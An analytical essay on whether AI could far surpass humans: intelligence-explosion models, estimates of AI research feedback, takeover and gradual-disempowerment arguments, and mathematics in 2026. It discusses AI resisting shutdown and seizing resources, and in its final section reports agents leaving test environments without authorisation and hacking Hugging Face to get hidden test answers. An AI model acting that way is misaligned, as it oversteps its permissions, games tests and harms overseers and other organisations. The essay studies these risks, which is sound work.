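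Bottlenecks could also slow AI's self-improvement. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating power may well be among the slow parts. Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes a chip harder to cool.

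Thorstad's last reason is that performance tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

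This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Neither scale is the true one, so the chess record cannot show that intelligence grows slowly in response to computing power unless there is some reason to prefer Elo as a measure of intelligence.

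The other reasons are stronger. Physical constraints mean that growth must end, but not necessarily near the human level. Growth could slow much sooner because new ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks arise. How much these slow it depends on numbers that Thorstad does not try to estimate for AI research.

### Bostrom on the speed of improvement

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the most detailed case for a fast intelligence explosion. He distinguishes a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, from a moderate one, lasting months or years, and considers one or the other highly likely. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and grows without limit as the time approaches 18 months.

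In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a system does its own design work, doubling its intelligence might double the effort available. With constant recalcitrance, that gives exponential growth. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve. Progress is then four times as fast, because twice the effort goes into a problem half as hard. This is the r = 2 column of the table.

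It would be surprising if intelligence became easier to improve as it increased. Bostrom's evidence is the history of computing, where he estimates that capacity doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort actually grew eighteenfold. A chip's capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. With both corrections, the record suggests that intelligence has been getting harder to improve.

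Bostrom also describes ways in which a new AI might improve rapidly, such as reading the whole Library of Congress or running on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long. Bostrom further suggests that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to its own design. In 2024 Thorstad dismissed these suggestions as hopes without evidence. That is still a fair criticism of the first, but the second has more support now, because AI companies use general-purpose models in their own research.

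### Acceleration despite diminishing returns

Defenders of an explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find. Their reply is that AI could supply new researchers faster than the problems get harder. Ord sets out the mathematics, which starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, L for the amount of research labour, and δ for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential and an explosion is impossible.

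Now let AI do the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen by λ, so it is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, even with no new computers. For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The exponent is then 0.5 with a fixed human staff, as in the slowest column of the table, and 1.3 with AI researchers, which leads to an asymptote. But if β is 0.9, the exponent with AI researchers is only 0.9, and growth is slower than exponential.

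This shows that diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion, but it does not show that one will happen. Thorstad himself observes that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models. The two sides disagree about whether λ exceeds β in AI research, and whether it would continue to through many rounds of improvement. Ord adds that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. He still treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

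Economists have had a similar dispute about output. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI able to replace human workers could push world economic growth to 30 percent a year, even as ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are extremely sensitive to their assumptions. A small change in one number determines whether growth levels off or runs to infinity, and nobody knows whether returns measured today would hold in an economy full of AI workers. The paper allows that the feedback might work in AI research, so its criticism applies more strongly to growth in the wider economy, where someone has to buy what the machines produce.

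### Why an asymptote is hard to reach

Ord argues that the standard equation makes the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability becomes infinite by a certain date, look easier to reach than it is. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential has this result, but other equations allow such growth without it. For example, if an AI's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date.

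More seriously, the equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time from one AI to the next the generation time. If it is always a year and each AI is a thousand times as capable as its predecessor, capability grows by a factor of 10^30 in ten years, which is enormous but finite. As long as the generation time is fixed, no amount of progress per generation can produce an asymptote.

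The result changes if generations get shorter fast enough. If each takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number fit into a finite time, and capability passes every finite level within that time even if each generation adds only one point. Shorter generations alone are not enough. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only a finite number finish by any given date.

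An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, can take seconds, but they soon run out unless the model itself changes. Training a better model takes months, and developing the next kind of chipmaking machine can take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably without getting any of them close to zero.

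Ord therefore sketches a less dramatic explosion than Good does. In Ord's version, progress begins at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each new generation of AI takes less time to develop and growth speeds up. Once that time is about as short as it can be, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then finally levels off at some ceiling.

Even if a measure of AI ability did rise to infinity, that might mean little. Engineers often rate a machine by its average time between failures. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a set of routine tasks, that average would become infinite, but its success rate would only have reached 100 percent, and the AI could still be worse than people at everything else.

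### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues estimated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computers. This is a lower threshold than an explosion, which they define strictly as capability going to infinity. They calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point of AI capability to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. They estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent, and probably rising.

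The calculation measures AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation estimates how much further improvement an extra point leads to. More capable AI makes research more productive, which makes algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes AI more capable. If an extra point leads to at least one further point, the loop sustains itself.

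Cunningham and colleagues had data on two of the three links. An older estimate suggests that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient every year. Research staff and computing power for experiments were also roughly tripling, so Cunningham's team assumes that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency. For the link from efficiency to capability, they compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them, and assumed that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then adds about 0.065 of a point to a model's score. Adding a whole point takes an efficiency gain of about 15 percent, so each point must raise research productivity by that much.

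The 9 percent comes from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues measured from February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Capability rose by 16 points between the model released then and Claude Opus 4.8, and a 9 percent gain for each point multiplies productivity by about four. At that rate, each extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, so the feedback adds to progress but could not keep it accelerating on its own.

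Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the 9 percent could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since people judge their own productivity poorly. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points works out to only about 4 percent per point. Research needs computing power as well as engineers, so making engineers four times as productive does not make research four times as productive.

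But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, which can hide a recent jump. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last four. Each of those last points would have been worth about 28 percent, well above the threshold. No published data show whether anything like this happened, but there are signs the effect is growing. In a comparison of decisions about how to proceed with AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model from April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time.

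The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. A more recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean that each unit of effort achieves less, which would raise the threshold again. The two figures are therefore too uncertain to show that AI is safely below the threshold, though they are better evidence that it is close.

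Crossing the line might not lead to superintelligence either. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is most likely in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI could improve quickly at those tasks but slowly at work that requires judgement. It might also speed up one part of AI research, run out of gains to make there and slow down again. More generally, Ord argues that measurements taken over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback may change later.

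### What Google DeepMind has said about its own progress

AI companies know more about this than anyone else, but their public statements are hard to combine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved.

Seven weeks after Argon's release, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was explaining how Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers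 design models, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

Both statements could be true. The report is about Argon, the first of the four models, and the later ones may have benefited more. "Self-improvement" can also mean only that AI helps with parts of the work, which can matter a great deal before it noticeably shortens the whole process from idea to finished model. But each statement also suited its occasion, since a safety report is more reassuring if it finds little acceleration, and an interview about new products is more impressive if it describes a lot. Without published measurements, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference is due to new facts.

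Anthropic says that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The figure measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. A research team that hands a quarter of its tasks to AI may save very little time if its experiments still take just as long to finish.

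Frequent releases don't prove that AI is getting better at improving AI. A process can keep producing better systems without itself improving, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving systems.

The companies could fairly easily provide more useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

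### Surpassing humans without an explosion

An intelligence explosion in the strict sense, with capability approaching infinity by some date, is very unlikely. The time each generation of AI takes to produce the next would have to shrink towards zero, and nobody has shown how that could happen. A long period of hyperbolic growth that stops short of infinity is possible, but the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom do not show that it is likely, and current measurements cannot settle the question.

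However, AI could overtake people without explosive growth. If a capability of 100 in the table's example represents the best human experts, AI reaches that level at time 0.99 with r at 2, about 4.6 with r at 1, and 18 with r at 0.5. All three curves pass the human level, but with a higher r, AI gets there sooner and is improving faster when it does.

AI could stall before then if it reached a limit. Ord lists several possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Some of these may prevent AI from matching people at work that nobody has written down. But there is no reason to expect them all to fall at the human level, which reflects the history of one species rather than a law of nature. AI has already solved some mathematical problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians.

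AI could also progress without improving itself. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, largely because companies spent more money. This growth cannot continue forever, because its cost would eventually exceed what the world economy can afford. Local opposition is also an obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the growth could still continue long enough to matter. Thorstad's argument does not rule this out. He says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge, and he disputes claims about machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

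A modest amount of self-improvement could also make a large difference. In Thorstad's bottleneck example, one-tenth of the work cannot be sped up, but research can still go almost ten times faster. Ord considers what would happen if AI made its own development ten times faster and changed nothing else. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, which he thinks would be dangerously fast even though progress would never become infinitely fast.

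The first premise of the argument from fear to distrust is only that AI may far surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly, and that premise still holds. Someone who gives up the idea of an intelligence explosion should expect more warning, and more chances to correct mistakes, than the minutes or days Bostrom describes would allow. But it would be a mistake to conclude that people will remain the most capable thinkers.

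## What humans would lose by being surpassed

The second premise of the argument from fear to distrust is that humans could lose something of great value if AI far surpasses them. This could refer to any of four losses. AI might outperform people at things they take pride in doing well. It might take over their economic and social roles, so that nobody needs their work. People might lose control over collective decisions, such as which laws to pass or whether to go to war. Or humanity might die out. These losses differ enormously in seriousness, and evidence that one will happen is often not evidence that the others will.

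### Four separate losses

People can keep their role after a machine outperforms them. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. As djbinder points out, professional players can still compete with each other however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people.

People can also lose their economic role without losing political control. Retired people in a democracy do little paid work, but they vote, and politicians work hard to please them. If machines did all the work and everyone lived on a share of the profits, the whole population might be in that position. Whether the arrangement would last is less certain, because today's pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs.

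Losing control need not lead to extinction, since a people can survive, and in some ways flourish, with very little say over the society it lives in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, yet these cultures have little influence within the states that now surround them.

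AI would not need to surpass human intelligence to cause human extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that a flawed and fairly stupid AI in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever a few programmed conditions hold. Someone who fears that AI will kill many people may therefore be right for reasons unrelated to machines surpassing human intelligence.

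### The gorilla comparison and the resource-seeking argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that by building machines more intelligent than itself, humanity would put itself in the position of gorillas. Gorillas and humans share an ancestor, but the human line became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide to do about forests, mines and hunting. Gorillas are much stronger than people, and few people wish them harm. They are in danger mainly because people want to use the places where they live for other things.

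The comparison shows that a less intelligent species can end up at the mercy of a more intelligent one. But machines might not behave as humans did, because humans, unlike machines, evolved to compete for food and territory. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom argued that machines could behave similarly even without evolved drives.

Suppose an AI system chooses its actions by how well they promote some goal. Whatever the goal, the system can probably achieve more of it with more money, energy and computing power. It will probably achieve less if someone switches it off or changes its goal. A capable system therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist interference, even though nobody designed it to do either. Omohundro's 2008 example is a robot built only to play chess. It would play better with more computers and could not play at all if someone unplugged it, so it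 has a reason to acquire computers and stay plugged in. Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

The system would then have a reason to harm people, because they use resources it could use and may try to shut it down. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung briefly argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what people intended), so an AI with such goals will try to do it.

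However, a reason to do something is not always strong enough to act on. A student who wants high marks has a reason to steal the exam paper, but most students don't, because they think it is wrong or fear getting caught. An AI system might also have limits built into its goals, or might expect to lose more by resisting than it would gain. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. The resource-seeking argument identifies a pressure on capable systems, and how much harm that pressure would do depends on their goals and how relentlessly they pursue them.

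### How far the takeover argument reaches

Humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, which is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions. Illegitimate power over others leaves them worse off by definition, but power to do things can grow without making anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do many things, while her patients gain years of life in which to do things themselves. The resource-seeking argument is about this second kind of power, so an AI could gain the power it describes without humans losing theirs.

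Bales then describes three kinds of disempowerment that might follow anyway. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, because they cannot, say, get food and shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. The last can happen without the others. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and flourishing there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation across it. People would have no say in most of what civilisation became. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

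The outcome depends heavily on how ambitious AI systems' goals are. A system whose goal is to give advice on a single share trade within the next minute needs few resources and has no use for control over society. If its goal is instead to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, more resources always help, and even minor human interference reduces what it can earn. Widespread incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible with the second kind of goal. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

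An AI that set out to control people would also have to be powerful enough to overcome them but still have some use for their labour or something to fear from them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. This is only slightly reassuring, because a more powerful system could still ruin people by taking the resources they live on. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade. Countries often trade instead of conquering each other, since war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, possibly from people allied with other AI systems.

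Bales concludes that if Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are right about how capable, ambitious and uncontrolled future AI will be, the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is himself sceptical of takeover. His paper sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together deprive people of control without any of them aiming to.

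### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system seized power and each one did exactly what its users asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice are the obvious ways people steer them, but this dependence may matter more. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to keep it going. If AI supplied the labour and the thinking instead, people would lose this protection, which few of them know they have.

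In the economy, this dependence works through wages. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent of the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want her money, which she has mainly because somebody pays for her work. If machines did that work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income unless someone redistributed the profits. Businesses would then have less reason to produce what most people want.

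Governments have also depended on people. A state that needs educated taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have similar incentives. Such a state might also automate its police and army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which is one reason even dictators avoid antagonising everyone at once.

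Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the milder, relative form, people stay prosperous and may even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Humans could go extinct if they could no longer get enough resources to survive.

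Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make this difficult to stop, even if people noticed it. A company that has a person review every decision may lose business to a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fall behind one that automates them. Remedies can also create new weaknesses. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, citizens come to depend on it for their income just when it no longer needs their taxes.

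Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture leaves out politics. It shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and its feedback loops only ever make things worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. In a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may organise against it long before it can, and the resulting conflict could slow AI's spread, reverse it or redirect it. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval caused by anticipation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

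This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken strikes, boycotts and protests. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a protest is easier to suppress if surveillance can predict it. Opposition would therefore be most effective early on, when people had lost little and had the least reason to protest. It is hard to predict from past technologies whether opposition would come in time, since none of them could replace human thinking so widely. The second premise is only that humans *could* lose something of great value, and Jedlička's objection does not rule that out.

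### Whether intelligence brings power

Critics of these arguments often object that intelligence is different from power. Richards and colleagues illustrate this with an extinction in the Late Devonian period, when plants spread and diversified, which changed the atmosphere and may have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They conclude that intelligence doesn't decide which species destroys another. They add that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent system would have as much reason to preserve humans as humans have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

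The plants show that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but the gorilla comparison requires only that intelligence can be an advantage, and the plants don't disprove that. The point about dependence is stronger, because needing people does limit what AI could do alone. But that dependence would not protect people from being controlled, since kings depended on peasants and still ruled them. It would also weaken as companies automated more industries, which Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them to do.

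Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a different version of the objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that safety depends on how much power AI systems have to change the world, which is distinct from how intelligent they are. Human power has grown enormously since prehistory, while human brains have barely changed, because people acquired better tools and institutions. They see AI as another such tool and think people can decide how much authority to give it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it.

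Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a program cannot control what it has no means of affecting, however intelligent it is. But intelligence is often a reason for others to grant power. Employers promote people who are good at their jobs, and they have the same reason to give capable machines more authority. Bales lists voluntary handovers of power among the conditions that would make a takeover easier, and such handovers are the main mechanism in gradual disempowerment. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether firms and governments will limit the authority they give AI when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

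A related objection is that people already live under organisations that are more capable than any individual. Nobody could design an airliner alone, and a tax authority knows more about the tax code than any taxpayer. Most people cope with this, so they might cope with superintelligence too.

Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests a reply. Existing organisations consist of people, who can question an order, leak a document or resign, whereas an organisation that ran on AI might need no such people. Even organisations made up of people can act against the public interest. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and popular culture, although smoking could harm its own employees too. People can live safely under something more capable than themselves if it depends on them or answers to them, and the objection gives no reason to think that AI would do either.

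### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are one group learning what being surpassed is like. djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often research papers mention them. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, most of them in a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

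djbinder found no sign that AI mostly settles false conjectures, which need only a single counterexample. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Some mathematicians recognised their own work in the new proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to a large set of results that OpenAI released on October 6. Roman Sauer described his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was "stunned" to see the trick, and two papers that built on it, used in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

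There are signs that young mathematicians are losing their role as well. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports the main results:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
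| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Prospect of a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |

Of the respondents, 55 percent also disliked using AI for research and 31 percent liked it, but many use it anyway. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, more than 60 percent of those who use AI in their research pay for it themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly because they fear falling behind in the race to publish.

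These answers show how young mathematicians feel about their prospects, but not how many will leave. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to respond. But almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the survey may understate how worried they are now.

Mathematicians may have more to lose than Go players did. A Go player who loses to a program can still enjoy an even match with a friend. But mathematics is cumulative, as djbinder says, so a student who has spent three years on a problem cannot be the first to solve it once a machine has. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI. Researchers may respond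 by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would damage mathematics as well as their careers.

How much mathematicians lose also depends on what mathematics is for. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and that theorems are only a means to it. On that view, a proof of 17 million lines that nobody has understood leaves mathematicians with plenty to do. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that the profession should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on understanding, judging and explaining them. This may only postpone the loss, since AI might also come to explain proofs better than people do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics but recognises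 that some people would happily leave the understanding to AI too.

Mathematicians also had little control over what happened to their field. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people mocked that sentence, since mathematicians have never needed permission to prove things. Aaronson shares the amusement and says the group does not speak for the profession, though he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. A more reasonable version of the complaint is that a few companies changed the working lives of thousands of people who had no part in the decision. But people at OpenAI made that decision, so mathematicians lost influence to other humans, which is different from humanity losing it to machines.

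### Whether lost standing is a harm in itself

Suppose that AI outperformed everyone at everything, but people kept their incomes, political control and safety. Some would say that they had lost nothing important, since hardly anyone has ever been the best in the world at anything, and people who sing in amateur choirs don't suffer because opera singers exist. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students, similarly argues that mathematics, like dancing and speaking, is a human practice by definition, so machines cannot take over all of it. But the guide accepts that it could become virtually impossible for a person to pursue mathematical expertise at a professional level. Music might suffer a similar loss if conservatoires closed, even though amateur choirs would survive.

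The survey of young mathematicians suggests that many of them would feel a loss. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 said they would be "very unhappy" and only 6 said "very happy". If they cared only about the answer, they would be glad to get it sooner. Part of their unhappiness is surely about careers, since they could no longer publish the solution themselves. But careers may not explain all of it. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, finds that the people he talks to are less worried about jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics.

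Humans surpassed by AI would no longer be the best, and they might also no longer be needed. Losing first place seems a minor harm, because very few people held it in any field and the rest took at most a vicarious pride in belonging to the cleverest species. Being needed matters to far more people. A retired engineer whose neighbours used to bring him their broken radios may miss the visits even though he never charged for a repair. People want their efforts to make a difference to someone, and they can lose the chance to do so even if they keep their income and their vote.

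People's standing doesn't depend only on their ability. A child wants her own father at the school play, even if another man would applaud more enthusiastically. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may compete in such relationships too, because it can offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people find scarce. Still, someone who loses one way of being useful can often find another, so lost standing is a real harm but usually a smaller one than losing control or dying.

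Being surpassed could matter more if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need them. The engineer's neighbours will probably go on treating him well out of friendship, but a government or an employer that no longer needs someone may have no comparable reason to do so. That person would then have lost bargaining power, even if the loss felt like wounded pride.

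## Whether a feared future can justify distrust today

The third premise of the argument from fear to distrust is that the prospect of AI surpassing humans is a reason to put less trust in something or someone that companies and governments now ask the public to trust. The obvious objection is that danger from later systems isn't evidence that today's systems give wrong answers.

Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a chatbot mistranslates one business letter in fifty. That rate is the same whether superintelligence will one day kill everyone or will never exist, so an importer learns nothing from either prospect about whether the chatbot translated her supplier's letter correctly. A physicist in 1939 who feared that uranium research would lead to a terrible bomb was right, but his fear gave him no reason to doubt the X-ray machine at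 his local hospital.

The objection succeeds against anyone who distrusts a chatbot's answers only because of what its successors might do. But people can distrust more than answers, and the fear could be relevant today in three ways. Present systems might already be failing in the feared way on a small scale. Safety tests might be less informative for systems that can detect when they are being tested. And companies that keep building something they call dangerous might not deserve the public's trust.

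### Small versions of the feared failure

Much of the fear of superhuman AI is that a capable system will pursue its task in ways nobody wanted and nobody can stop. If weaker systems already do this, but with less harm, there is some evidence for the fear today.

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, and CBS News, in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some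 properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents and then found a fourth. A May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to the news site The Decoder. The failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble.

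The OpenAI case closely matches the resource-seeking argument that a capable system has a reason to acquire whatever helps it reach its goal. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get the test's hidden answers.

Newspapers said the agent had gone "rogue", a word many critics object to because it attributes motives that the evidence does not show. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. The Associated Press has told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote the column, compares the agent to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, which takes motivation and an ability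 to spot patterns but is not an act of rebellion.

The critics are right about the word "rogue", since nothing published about these incidents shows that an agent resented its makers or wanted freedom. But the resource-seeking argument does not depend on malice, and Omohundro's chess robot had none. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. He also rejects the idea that the agent simply followed instructions, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

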